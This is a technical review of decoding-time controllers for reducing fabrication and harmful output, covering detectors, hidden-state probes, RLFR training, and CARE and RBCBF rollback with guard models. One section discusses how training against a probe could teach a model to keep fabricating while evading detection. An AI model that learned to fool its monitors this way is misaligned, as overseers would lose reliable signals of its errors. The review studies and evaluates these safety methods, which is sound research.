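*LettucePrevent* (Beccard, 2026) describes a controller for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from documents supplied in its prompt. The controller is a logits processor, a function that the generation software calls on the model's logits before choosing a token. It passes the highest-ranked candidate tokens to a detector, which compares each one with the documents. The controller then subtracts a large penalty from the logits of the candidates that the detector classifies as unsupported.

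Suppose the prompt contains the dictionary entry that places Tveitnes's childhood in Trondheim, and the penalty is 5. Subtracting 5 from a token's logit divides its probability by about 148 before the software rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

| Town | Model | Detector flags all wrong towns | Detector misses Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Oslo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
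| Trondheim | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Stavanger | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Paris | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A detector that flags every wrong town makes the right answer almost certain, even though the model ranked it third. But if the detector misses Oslo, the probability of that wrong answer more than doubles, because much of the blocked towns' probability shifts to it.

To save time, the controller skips the check when the top token's probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong town name with a probability of 0.96 goes into the text unchecked. The controller therefore misses some errors that the model is confident about and that a check against the document could have caught.

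### Checking numbers with a rule

The simpler of Beccard's two detectors uses no trained model. It rejects any number written in digits that doesn't occur in the document. Beccard tested it on 942 prompts asking for summaries.

| Model | Unsupported numbers without check | With check | Change | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68 | 23 | −66.2% | 5.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 157 | 22 | −86.0% | 9.0% |
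| Llama-2-7B | 71 | 25 | −64.8% | 5.8% |

These counts cover only numbers written in digits. Some models wrote numbers as words, which the check did not catch. Beccard's thesis, *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), also reports that the reduction was 51.9 to 64.8% with those included. About two dozen unsupported numbers in digits remained for each model, although the rule should have blocked them all. Beccard suspects that the cause is beam search, which develops several versions of the text in parallel, because a number suppressed in one version can return through another.

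The rule checks whether a number occurs in the document, not whether the text uses it correctly. If a report gives revenue of 2400 million for 2021 and 3100 million for 2022, the detector accepts "2400 million in 2022" but blocks the correct statement that revenue rose by 700 million. The rule is therefore useful for text that should repeat figures from a document, but not for text that calculates new ones.

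### Detecting errors in unfinished text

Other claims need a trained detector, and most detectors learn from complete texts. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained one that reaches an F1 of 79.2% when it classifies whether a finished answer contains an unsupported claim. F1 combines the share of real errors that the detector finds with the share of its warnings that are right. A smaller version reaches 76.8%, according to KR Labs, which publishes it. When Beccard ran the smaller version inside the generation loop, where it had to classify single tokens in unfinished text, its F1 was only 35.6%. That task is different and harder, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 76.8%.

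Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, define an unfinished text as supported if some sensible completion of it would follow from the source. If the source says that Tveitnes grew up in Trondheim, "Tveitnes grew up in" is supported because the sentence can still end in Trondheim, but "Tveitnes grew up in Bergen" is not. Earlier controllers avoided judging unfinished text by having the model complete it for each candidate and checking the result. That is slow, and an error in the completion can count against a supported candidate.

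Harary and colleagues trained a 1B model on unfinished texts instead. On RAGTruth texts cut off at different points, it reached an F1 of 47.6, compared with 33.3 for the best existing detector of similar size and 27.5 for the same model before this training. When the text ended in the first third of a sentence, the training raised its F1 from 4.9 to 27.0. With this model as a controller, a 3B Llama model wrote summaries as faithful as an 8B model's, at the same speed and with half the memory.

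Beccard also trained a 68-million-parameter detector for unfinished text. It reads only from left to right, so its classification of a token never depends on later words, and one pass over a finished answer provides a training example for every token. Its F1 was 38.9%, slightly better than the smaller LettuceDetect model, and it took 11.6% less time to run. It found at most 44.1% of the unsupported tokens. If the F1 and that maximum come from the same setting, only about 35% of the tokens it rejected were actually unsupported.

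### The tokenization problem

On 450 prompts, the trained detector clearly reduced unsupported passages in only one of three models.

| Model | Passages without check | With check | Change | Skips check above | Extra time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,808 | 1,741 | −3.7% | 0.99 | 7.7 s (102%) |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 2,232 | 2,269 | +1.7% | 0.80 | 10.6 s (144%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 2,837 | 2,082 | −26.6% | never | 72.1 s (742%) |

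Neither of the first two changes was statistically significant. For Llama-2-7B, the controller raised the average time 8.4-fold, from about 10 to 82 seconds, and the slowest text took 251 seconds.

Beccard attributes the difference to tokenization. Language models split words into tokens in different places, and Beccard trained the detector on text split the way Llama-3.1 splits it. Suppose the right answer is Trondheim and a model is about to write Tromsø. If the model splits the word into "Tr" and "omsø", the detector should accept the first token, which could still lead to Trondheim, and veto the second. If it splits the word into "Trom" and "sø", the detector should veto the first. A detector that has learned where errors become visible in one tokenization may react too late or veto a harmless fragment in another. The software can't wait for the word to end, because by then the earlier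 tokens are already in the text.

This explanation is plausible, but the results don't establish it. Llama-2's tokenizer differs from Llama-3.1's, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens compared with 128,000. Mistral-7B v0.2 also has about 32,000, yet it showed no improvement. Llama-2 was also the only model for which the controller checked every token, which may explain the gain. A better test would check every token in all three models and retrain the detector for each tokenizer.

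The measurement also has weaknesses. The smaller LettuceDetect model, which counted the unsupported passages, was trained on the same RAGTruth data as the detector used during generation. Vetoes might therefore have steered the text towards wording that both models accept, without making it more accurate. The smaller model also rated Llama-2 as more prone to fabrication than Mistral, whereas the human annotations in RAGTruth imply the opposite. Finally, the table doesn't divide the number of unsupported passages by the number of claims, so a shorter text could look like an improvement.

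### Why a source document helps

With the dictionary entry in the prompt, a detector only has to check whether the entry supports "grew up in Bergen". Without it, a controller must already have stored where Tveitnes grew up, or search for sources and assess which to trust. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), an overview of the field, similarly argues that a model can use retrieved information more reliably than it can store everything. Searching during generation takes a lot of time and computation, so Obeso and colleagues trained probes on labels checked against the web beforehand.

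The two controllers differ mainly in how they use the information they have. LettucePrevent checks the candidate against the wording of the document. Token-Guard's main tests also put the passage in the prompt, but its first two stages compare the text with averaged activations, which mostly reflect the topic. Zhu and colleagues ran one test on open-domain questions, from the StrategyQA benchmark, in which Token-Guard raised a 7B Llama model's accuracy from 62.3% to 69.4%. LettucePrevent could not do this without a document. It also blocks true claims that the document omits, and it enforces any errors in the document.

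### Timing and strength

Token-Guard and LettucePrevent both act before a token enters the text, and only Token-Guard also makes repairs later. Neither study varied how far from the risky token the controller intervenes, so we can't tell from the results whether a veto works better at that token or a few tokens afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues varied how strictly and how often Token-Guard checks. Across 15 combinations of settings, F1 ranged from 45.3 at 95 seconds per answer to 57.3 at 206 seconds. In a second comparison, raising the token threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, along with the later thresholds, increased F1 from 42.2 to as much as 54.1. Stricter checking generally gave better answers but took longer. Several settings changed at once, so it isn't clear which mattered.

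Zhu and colleagues say they tuned these settings on training data, but the chosen combination has the same F1 as the main results, 51.03. If they tuned on the test questions, the gains may be somewhat inflated, though they didn't choose the highest-scoring combination.

Beccard tried different skip thresholds for each model. A skip threshold determines which tokens the detector checks. It does not affect the size of the penalty or how long after a warning the controller acts.

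## Probes on hidden states: stopping or correcting a fabrication

LettucePrevent needs a document to check the text against. A model that writes from memory has no such document, but its activations may still show that a claim is wrong. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on these activations to find fabricated names, dates and citations, then used the probes to stop a response. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to make a model correct its own text, and reported 58% fewer fabrications.

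### Labelling fabrications token by token

To train a probe, Obeso and colleagues needed text in which the fabricated tokens were marked. They wrote more than 20,000 prompts, a set called LongFact++ that Chakrabarti later used. Most are questions about narrow topics, and the rest are requests for biographies, research overviews with references, or the background to US court cases. Several models answered the prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then identified the entities in each answer and marked each one as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. For training, the researchers treated the last two as fabricated.

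Min and colleagues checked atomic facts, which are rewritten sentences with no exact place in the original text, whereas an entity such as "Bergen" has a definite first and last token. A real entity also counts as fabricated if it is wrong in its context, so Claude should mark the city of Bergen as unsupported in the sentence about Tveitnes.

Some errors have no single wrong entity. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the person and the academy may both be real even though the election never happened. Claude often marked the whole phrase in such cases. The median marked passage was five tokens long, and about one in ten had 13 or more.

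These labels contain many errors. The human annotator's 84% agreement is based on only 50 labels, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. That check also covered only passages Claude had picked out, so it couldn't reveal errors that Claude overlooked. In the test with planted errors, Claude failed to pick out about a fifth of them, but correctly labelled all those it did pick out. The planted errors were in rewritten Wikipedia passages, which are probably easier to check than a model's own inventions.

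### The probe and its loss

The probe computes a score between 0 and 1 for each token:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$, taken from a layer about 95% of the way through the network. Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. A weighted sum of 0 gives a score of 0.50 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The model computes the hidden states anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. But the model computes the hidden state of "Bergen" only once "Bergen" is in the text, so the probe can score a token only after the model has written it.

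The usual training loss for such a classifier is binary cross-entropy (BCE), which is $-\log p$ for a fabricated token and $-\log(1-p)$ for any other. Applied to every token of a marked passage, it penalises the probe for giving low scores to harmless words. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore added a second term that looks only at the highest score in each passage:

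$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\big).$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a fabrication and 0 otherwise. The factor $a_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a marked passage and 1 elsewhere. The lower weight elsewhere also limits the effect of fabrications that Claude missed. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the loss uses every token at first and only the highest score in each passage by the end.

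If Claude marked "grew up in Bergen" as unsupported and the probe gave the four words 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, the token-by-token loss would be 8.5 before weighting. Nearly all of that would come from "grew up in", which isn't wrong. The span-max loss would be only 0.22, because it uses only the highest score. If Claude marked the phrase as supported instead, the span-max loss would be 1.61, and training would push the score of "Bergen" down.

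A second version of the probe uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers, so training can change the hidden states as well as the probe that reads them. This improves detection but can change what the model writes. When nothing limited those changes, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 35.9% of the time. Obeso and colleagues then penalised the KL divergence from the original model's next-token distributions. At a suitable penalty strength, the MMLU score rose to 71.2% and the preference rate to 52.8%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. The linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, reached an AUROC of 0.854.

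### How much the probes detect

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The first two tests use long answers. The probes were not trained on the medical questions in the second test or the mathematical questions in the fourth.

| Test | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
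| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Obeso and colleagues computed semantic entropy by sampling ten continuations of the text before each entity. Chakrabarti had compared claims with fresh answers to the prompt, which don't share that text. Sampling from the same context is a fairer test of what the model was likely to write next, but semantic entropy still did much worse than one pass with a probe.

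A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many errors. At a threshold that flags 10% of the supported entities in LongFact answers, the LoRA probe finds 72% of the fabricated ones and the linear probe 65%. In a text with 80 supported and 20 fabricated entities, the LoRA probe would catch about 14 of the fabricated entities and wrongly flag eight supported ones.

On Llama-3.1-8B's text, the probe's AUROC was similar within each common type of entity, including dates, people and organisations, so its score can't come only from learning that precise dates and citations are often invented. The probe might still partly be detecting obscurity, since models invent more details about little-known people. Comparing true claims about obscure subjects with false claims about well-known ones would test this.

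Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear formula with a small neural network. On LongFact answers by Qwen2.5-7B, they report an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the share of fabrications found rose only from 69% to 70%. Their AUROCs also match their accuracies to four decimal places, which is unlikely for two different measures, so I would not read much into the gain.

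### Stopping at the first alarm

Obeso and colleagues turned the LoRA probe into a controller that ends the response if any token's score passes a threshold and substitutes an admission such as "I don't know". They tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. With a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%.

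Multiplying the two rates shows what the controller gained and lost per 100 questions.

| Model | Wrong answers, no controller | With controller | Right answers, no controller | With controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.9 | 9.5 | 21.2 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 24.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.4 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 9.9 | 4.4 | 1.3 |

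The controller removed 80 to 87% of the wrong answers, but also 46 to 71% of the right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of right answers too large for practical use.

The same rule would work far worse on a biography, because a single alarm ends the whole response. If each supported entity has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, a response with 40 supported entities and no fabrications would be completed only 1.5% of the time. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more fabrications. Long text needs a controller that acts only on the flagged claim and lets the rest of the response continue.

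### Having the model reconsider a claim

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, built such a controller for Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), uses four probes.

Two of the probes monitor the text. The localisation probe divides it into claims by predicting whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. The classification probe uses the activations across a whole claim to estimate the probability that the claim is fabricated. Both were trained on about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers to LongFact++. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted these claims and checked them with web search, labelling 65.5% supported, 22.9% unsupported and 11.6% impossible to verify. Prasad and colleagues count only the unsupported claims as fabrications, so their rates aren't comparable with those of Obeso and colleagues.

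When a claim scores at least 0.7, the controller sends the model a separate prompt saying that a "student" wrote the text and a grader has flagged the claim. The model must write a short continuation that maintains, retracts or corrects the claim. The controller inserts any retraction or correction directly after the claim. The sentence about Tveitnes might then read "grew up in Bergen... actually, let me check that. She grew up in Trondheim, not Bergen". Unlike rollback, this leaves the error in the text, but the model continues from the corrected version.

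The other two probes supply the rewards for training. Gemini graded more than 650,000 of the model's corrections and retractions. One probe learned to predict the grades for corrections, and the other learned to predict the grades for retractions. During training, the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. The probes score the responses, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Gemma itself checks that the responses are readable and specific, and vague ones get no reward.

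The reward is up to 0.95 for a correction and at most 0.65 for a retraction, because withdrawing a claim is easier than knowing the right answer. The training also adjusts the rewards to aim for 60% corrections and 40% retractions. Even so, the model learned to retract before it learned to correct. After 60 training steps, it retracted half of the fabrications the monitor caught and corrected under 3%. After 360 steps, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

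Probes made computing the rewards much cheaper. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimate that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost about $344,000.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The reported 58% comes from a setting where the model writes 32 candidates for each flagged claim. The controller follows the action most candidates chose and inserts the candidate that the reward probe scores highest. Fabrications per response, averaged over three runs, fell in three steps.

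| Stage | Fabrications per response | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model writing without insertions | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model with insertions in its text | 9.6 | 35 |
| After crediting the claims that insertions resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

In the last step, the insertions resolved 3.1 fabrications per response. They also altered 0.9 correct claims, which Prasad and colleagues count as new errors, so the net gain was 2.2. The largest step, 35 points, comes from the model fabricating less in text that contains insertions.

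Their data also allow a comparison of training and insertion separately, with only one candidate per claim.

| Model | Corrections kept outside the text | Corrections inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 31% |
| Trained | 31% | 57% |

Training and insertion each add about 25 points, whether or not the other is used. The 31% for the trained model without insertion applies only if a reader sees the corrections beside the text, because the text itself still contains the false claims. Choosing among 32 candidates instead of writing one adds only about a point to the combined result.

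Training mainly improved the corrections and retractions. When the controller kept them outside the text, training raised the share of caught fabrications they resolved from 17% to 52%. Inserting them into the text reduced later fabrications even when the corrections were poor. With insertion, the original model resolved only 21% of the fabrications caught in its text, but the number of fabrications in that text still fell from 17.5 to 13.0.

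Such poor corrections should have helped much less if insertion worked only by removing false premises. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the insertions make the model more cautious as it writes. Writing fewer claims doesn't fully explain the improvement, because with the trained model and insertions, the number of claims fell only from 63.6 to about 59 per response, while the unsupported share fell from 28% to 16%. Inserting a fixed warning at the same places would show how much the content of a correction matters.

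### What the comparison leaves open

The results don't establish that intervention beats training in general. The rewards applied only to the corrections and retractions, so the 10-point reduction in ordinary writing was a side effect. Training the model directly to write fewer fabrications might achieve more. Prasad and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning on the graded corrections and retractions. In a single run, it gave a 39% reduction with insertion and 10% without, and the model's ordinary writing didn't improve.

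These results all come from one 12B model. Gemini labelled the training data, graded the corrections and counted the remaining fabrications. If it tends to label a certain kind of true claim as fabricated, the probes will learn to flag such claims, and removing them will count as an improvement in the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, but using a different grader would be a stronger test.

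The 58% also counts retractions and corrections equally. In the final text with insertions, the monitor caught 56% of the fabrications. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. A reader would see the right information for about one in eight of the fabrications.

With one candidate per claim, the trained model also altered almost every correct claim that the monitor wrongly flagged, whereas the original model left 29 to 44% of them unchanged. The trained model probably did this because the reward rules gave credit only for correcting or retracting. Choosing among 32 candidates had a similar effect even without training, with the original model leaving only 2 to 4% unchanged. Some retractions also went too far. In one response, the model invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case, and then retracted the claim that the case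 existed.

In about 3% of responses, a bad insertion disrupted the rest of the text. One insertion was a false statement that the model did not know the real case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*. The model then repeatedly described the case and retracted each description. This resembles snowballing, except that the controller introduced the false statement.

### The danger of training against a probe

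Training a model to lower a probe's score may make the model fabricate less. It may instead change the model's activations so that the model still fabricates but the probe no longer detects it.

Prasad and colleagues reduced this danger by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the trained model's text. Training can't change the copy's activations for a given text. The trained model could still produce wording that scores highly without being right, so they also penalised large departures from the earlier model and used the checks for readability and specificity.

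They saw no sign of either problem in 360 steps. Gemini's grades improved during training. After training, the reward probes worked about equally well on the activations of the original and the trained model, and 55% of caught fabrications were resolved with either. The monitoring probes caught 62% of the original model's fabrications and 61% of the trained model's when the controller kept corrections outside the text. But the training never rewarded low scores on the monitoring probes, so it gave the model no incentive to evade them. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might produce evasion.

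Training with a poor reward signal can fail even without evasion. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's written ratings of its own corrections as the reward, and the model fabricated more than it had before training.

### How quickly an alarm can come

The monitor in RLFR must wait for the end of a claim. Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, describes a detector that reacts sooner. It measures how much a token's hidden state changes direction between neighbouring layers:

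$$\delta^{(l)} = 1 - \cos\big(h^{(l)}, h^{(l-1)}\big).$$

This is 0 when the direction stays the same and 1 when the two states are at right angles. A small neural network combines these changes with the hidden states to score each token. In Badu's tests, the score crossed a threshold of 0.70 an average of 1.2 tokens after an error began. Among tokens in entities, 71.8% of those the detector flagged were part of a fabrication, and it flagged 68.4% of the fabricated ones. Stopping when the score crossed the threshold avoided an average of 18.4 further tokens in fabricated answers. The detector added only 0.3 milliseconds per token.

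In the Tveitnes sentence, an alarm 1.2 tokens late would come just after "Bergen", in time to stop the model from writing about the harbour and the father who piloted ships. Because the town would already be written, the controller would have to stop generation, add a correction or roll back. To block the town name, it would need a forecast, such as the one REAL sampling makes from the preceding words.

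The evidence for this speed is weak. PoP is a single-author preprint, and it gives no sample size for the timing, precision or recall at token level. Its main test used whole answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where it reached an AUROC of 0.755. Semantic entropy with five samples came close, at 0.741.

### Probes on unfamiliar text

A probe may learn features of its training text that don't carry over to other text. The LongFact probes kept their AUROC on medical questions, and they also detected wrong answers in mathematics, which has no entities to check. But when Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes only on short trivia answers, the AUROC on long answers was about 0.10 lower than with probes trained on long answers. Adding more short examples did not close the gap. Training on long answers and testing on short ones lowered the AUROC by less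 than 0.05.

Badu reports that PoP loses less than 3.5 percentage points of AUROC on other models and datasets, but one result in the paper shows a loss of 4.3. All of these tests used English text.

A stable AUROC also doesn't guarantee that the controller will behave the same way in a new domain. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so it doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount, but a controller with a fixed threshold would then raise more alarms. Anyone who uses a probe on a new kind of text would need to measure the false-alarm rate there and probably choose a new threshold.

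### Can a model read its own risk?

Chakrabarti argued that nothing in the model's own output reveals decoding risk. The probes predict fabrications, not the variance of the gap between the model and an oracle, so they don't refute the mathematics, but they do weaken the practical case for running an oracle. Chakrabarti's measure based on the gap separated tokens in unsupported claims from those in supported claims with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. The linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.87 without a second model. These scores aren't directly comparable because the models and units of text differ, but the probe's result shows that a controller can get a useful warning without an oracle.

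The labels came from outside the model, through Claude's web searches. But a linear probe has only one weight for each number in the hidden state, far too few to store the facts behind the labels. So it must rely mostly on information the model already computes.

Asking a model for this information works much less well than reading it with a probe. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether sentences in their own long answers contained a fabrication, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning the models for the task barely helped. Prasad and colleagues found a similar difference when they chose the best of 256 corrections written by the untrained Gemma. Choosing with the reward probes resolved 34% of the caught fabrications, compared with 22% when they used Gemma's ratings in words.

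Probes seem to rely mainly on what a model can detect by reading a claim, rather than on uncertainty specific to the model that wrote it. Obeso and colleagues ran each LoRA probe on text by other models, and the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text by the probe's own model. Probes on larger models did better on text from all the models, and text by larger models was harder to check. Both results would be expected if a probe can use only the knowledge in its own model.

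An oracle could still help with errors that a small model's activations don't reveal. If the small model has wrongly learned that Tveitnes grew up in Bergen, its activations may contain no sign of the error, but an oracle with better knowledge would still disagree. To find out how much of that disagreement the small model's activations can predict, researchers could train a probe on the variance of the gap itself, using the oracle only to produce the training labels.

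## CARE and RBCBF: going back and regenerating harmful text

Prasad and colleagues' controller leaves an error in the text and adds a correction. A controller with rollback instead deletes the error and has the model write again. Researchers have used rollback mainly against harmful content, such as instructions for a crime, where a correction would come too late.

### Why CARE waits for an alarm

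Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, first tested what happens when a controller intervenes at every token. They used contrastive decoding to steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct away from an "amateur", an uncensored version of the same model that they also instructed to ignore ethical limits. A setting $\alpha$ determines how strongly the amateur's logits count:

$$\ell'(x) = \ell_{\text{model}}(x) - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{amateur}}(x).$$

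On BeaverTails, a set of questions for testing safety, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 cut the share of harmful responses from 12.28% to 6.55%. But the intervention also changed responses that had been harmless without it. Their quality score, based on GPT-4o comparing them with its own answers, fell from 64.5 to nearly 0.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a controller should intervene only where the text is going wrong. But the formula probably causes part of the collapse. Subtracting logits amounts to dividing probabilities, so at $\alpha = 1$ a word that both models give a probability of 0.40 gets the same weight as one that both give 0.0001, and the result is no longer a sensible distribution over words.

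A second method, Args decoding, avoids this by considering only the model's ten most probable tokens and adding a safety score to each one's logit. When applied at every token and at full strength, it kept a quality score of 53.12, which shows that constant intervention doesn't always ruin the text, but it reduced harmful responses only to 11.59%.

### Buffer, guard and self-criticism

CARE holds back the newest tokens, 40 in the main tests, in a buffer that the reader can't see. Every 20 tokens, a guard model, which is a classifier trained to recognise harmful responses, checks the user's question and all the text so far. If it classifies the text as unsafe, the controller empties the buffer, resets the model to its state 40 tokens earlier and fills the buffer again using some intervention. It makes up to five attempts. If they all fail, generation continues anyway, so a harmful response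 can still get through.

Something has to change between attempts. Under greedy decoding, the model would write the same 40 tokens again, and even with random sampling it would still continue from the same question and opening.

Hu and colleagues therefore added a step they call introspection. The controller shows the model the question and its draft in a separate prompt and asks for a brief self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The controller puts this criticism at the start of the new buffer, and the model continues from there. If the criticism is longer than the buffer, the controller keeps only the first 40 tokens.

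The paper describes the process as invisible to the user, but the model's self-criticism stays in the response. In one example, the response to a request that threatened someone's privacy includes three apologies for earlier drafts.

### What CARE gained

Hu and colleagues presented the work at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The table compares the interventions at full strength, along with plain resampling, which has the model try again.

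| Intervention | Where it acts | Harmful responses | Quality | Average wait, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Every token | 6.55% | 0.01 | not given |
| Contrastive decoding | After rollback | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.7 |
| Args decoding | Every token | 11.59% | 53.12 | not given |
| Args decoding | After rollback | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.1 |
| Plain resampling | After rollback | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.2 |
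| Introspection | After rollback | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.1 |

Rollback improved safety and quality for both older methods. Introspection was about as safe as contrastive decoding and produced better responses. Plain resampling achieved little, which suggests that the question and the text already released usually cause the model to generate the same content again.

Much of the benefit of introspection comes from the apology itself. When the controller inserted only the fixed opening phrase, without asking the model to reflect, the harmful share was 6.09%. This achieved roughly 70% of the improvement that full introspection made over plain resampling. Asking for reflection without prescribing the phrase gave 5.79%. Prasad and colleagues found that even poor corrections reduced later fabrications, and the apology's effect fits their suggestion that an inserted admission makes a model more cautious.

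The safety figures are probably too favourable, because the same classifier both monitors the text and counts the harmful responses. Gemini similarly both labelled and counted fabrications for Prasad and colleagues. If a prompt causes the classifier to miss harmful text, the controller also fails to intervene.

A simpler variant rolls back once, then applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the response without further checks. At the four weaker settings, slightly more of its responses were harmful than with the full version. At the strongest setting, the variant was safer, lowering the harmful share from 4.57% to 3.54%, but quality fell from 49.63 to 45.41.

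### The price in waiting time

Every reader waits for the first buffer to fill, and each rollback adds another buffer's worth of waiting. With a buffer of $b$ tokens and $r$ rollbacks, the wait is

$$w = b(1+r).$$

The average of 57.1 tokens for introspection implies 0.43 rollbacks per response. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the average wait would be 1.1 seconds, and even harmless responses would wait 0.8 seconds. The measure leaves out the computing time of the guard, which has 13B parameters, nearly twice as many as the model it checks.

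Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of using extra time. With a 20-token buffer, allowing up to 28 attempts lowered the harmful share to about 4.5%, where it stopped improving. A 60-token buffer with a single retry lowered it to about 1%. A likely reason is that the guard also checks the text already released. If the harmful passage began there, the guard will keep flagging the text however many times the model replaces the last 20 tokens.

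The reported average wait for the 1% result is 120 tokens. With a 60-token buffer, that would mean an average of one rollback per response, more than twice the rate in the main test, so the actual wait with the longer buffer is uncertain.

### Finding where the trouble began

CARE always goes back to the start of the buffer. *RBCBF*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, chooses the rollback point based on how risk has built up over the text. It treats a violation as the accumulated result of earlier steps and goes back to the decisive ones. It aims to prevent recurrence, in which a hostile prompt keeps drawing the model back to the same unsafe response after each local repair.

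The value function in Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues' *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) offers a way to illustrate this build-up, though it is not RBCBF's own risk measure. For a prompt $X$ and the first $t$ tokens of a response, it is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues normally:

$$V_t = P(\text{safe}\mid X, Y_{1:t}).$$

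The total fall in this probability is the sum of the falls at each step:

$$V_0 - V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_{t-1}-V_t).$$

Suppose the model should refuse a request but writes the following, and the guard raises an alarm after the last phrase.

| Phrase just written | Chance of a safe ending | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | 0.95 | – |
| I see why you ask, | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| and here is how | 0.45 | 0.45 |
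| people do it. | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| The first step | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| is to buy | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The phrase "and here is how" added more than half of the risk, long before the text contained any instructions. Deleting the last two phrases would leave only a 40% chance of a safe ending, while going back to "I see why you ask," would restore it to 90%.

There is also a mathematical reason to go back to just before a large drop in the chance of a safe ending. Before the model writes a phrase, that chance is the average over all the phrases it might write, weighted by their probabilities. If the chosen phrase lowers the chance, the alternatives must average higher than the starting value. If "and here is how" had a probability of 10% and lowered the chance from 0.90 to 0.45, the alternatives would average (0.90 − 0.1 × 0.45) / 0.9 = 0.95.

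Work on code generation offers another way to choose the rollback point. The controller in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) checks each program statement as soon as the model writes it, and uses failed checks to decide whether to roll back. If the first rollback point is unusable or fails more than twice in a row, the controller goes back to the statement with the most uncertain token. Uncertainty is a weaker guide to harm than to coding errors, since a model can write a harmful sentence with little uncertainty.

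### Barrier functions

Going back is not enough if the model then makes the same choice again, so *RBCBF* also reshapes the next-token distribution with a method from control theory. A control barrier function, written $h$, is a number that is zero or positive as long as a system is inside a safe set and negative outside it. For a car approaching a wall, $h$ could be the remaining distance. The controller limits how quickly $h$ may fall from one step to the next:

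$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge \gamma\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, a car 10 metres from the wall must still be at least 8 metres away after one step and 6.4 metres away after two. After $k$ steps, $h$ is at least $\gamma^k$ times its starting value, so a car that obeys the rule never hits the wall.

Miyaoka and Inoue brought this idea to language models in *CBF-LLM* (2024) and developed it in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025). In their filter, $x$ is the text so far, and a classifier supplies $h$. The new distribution is

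$$q(t) \propto \begin{cases} p(t) & \text{if } h(x \oplus t) \ge \gamma\,h(x),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

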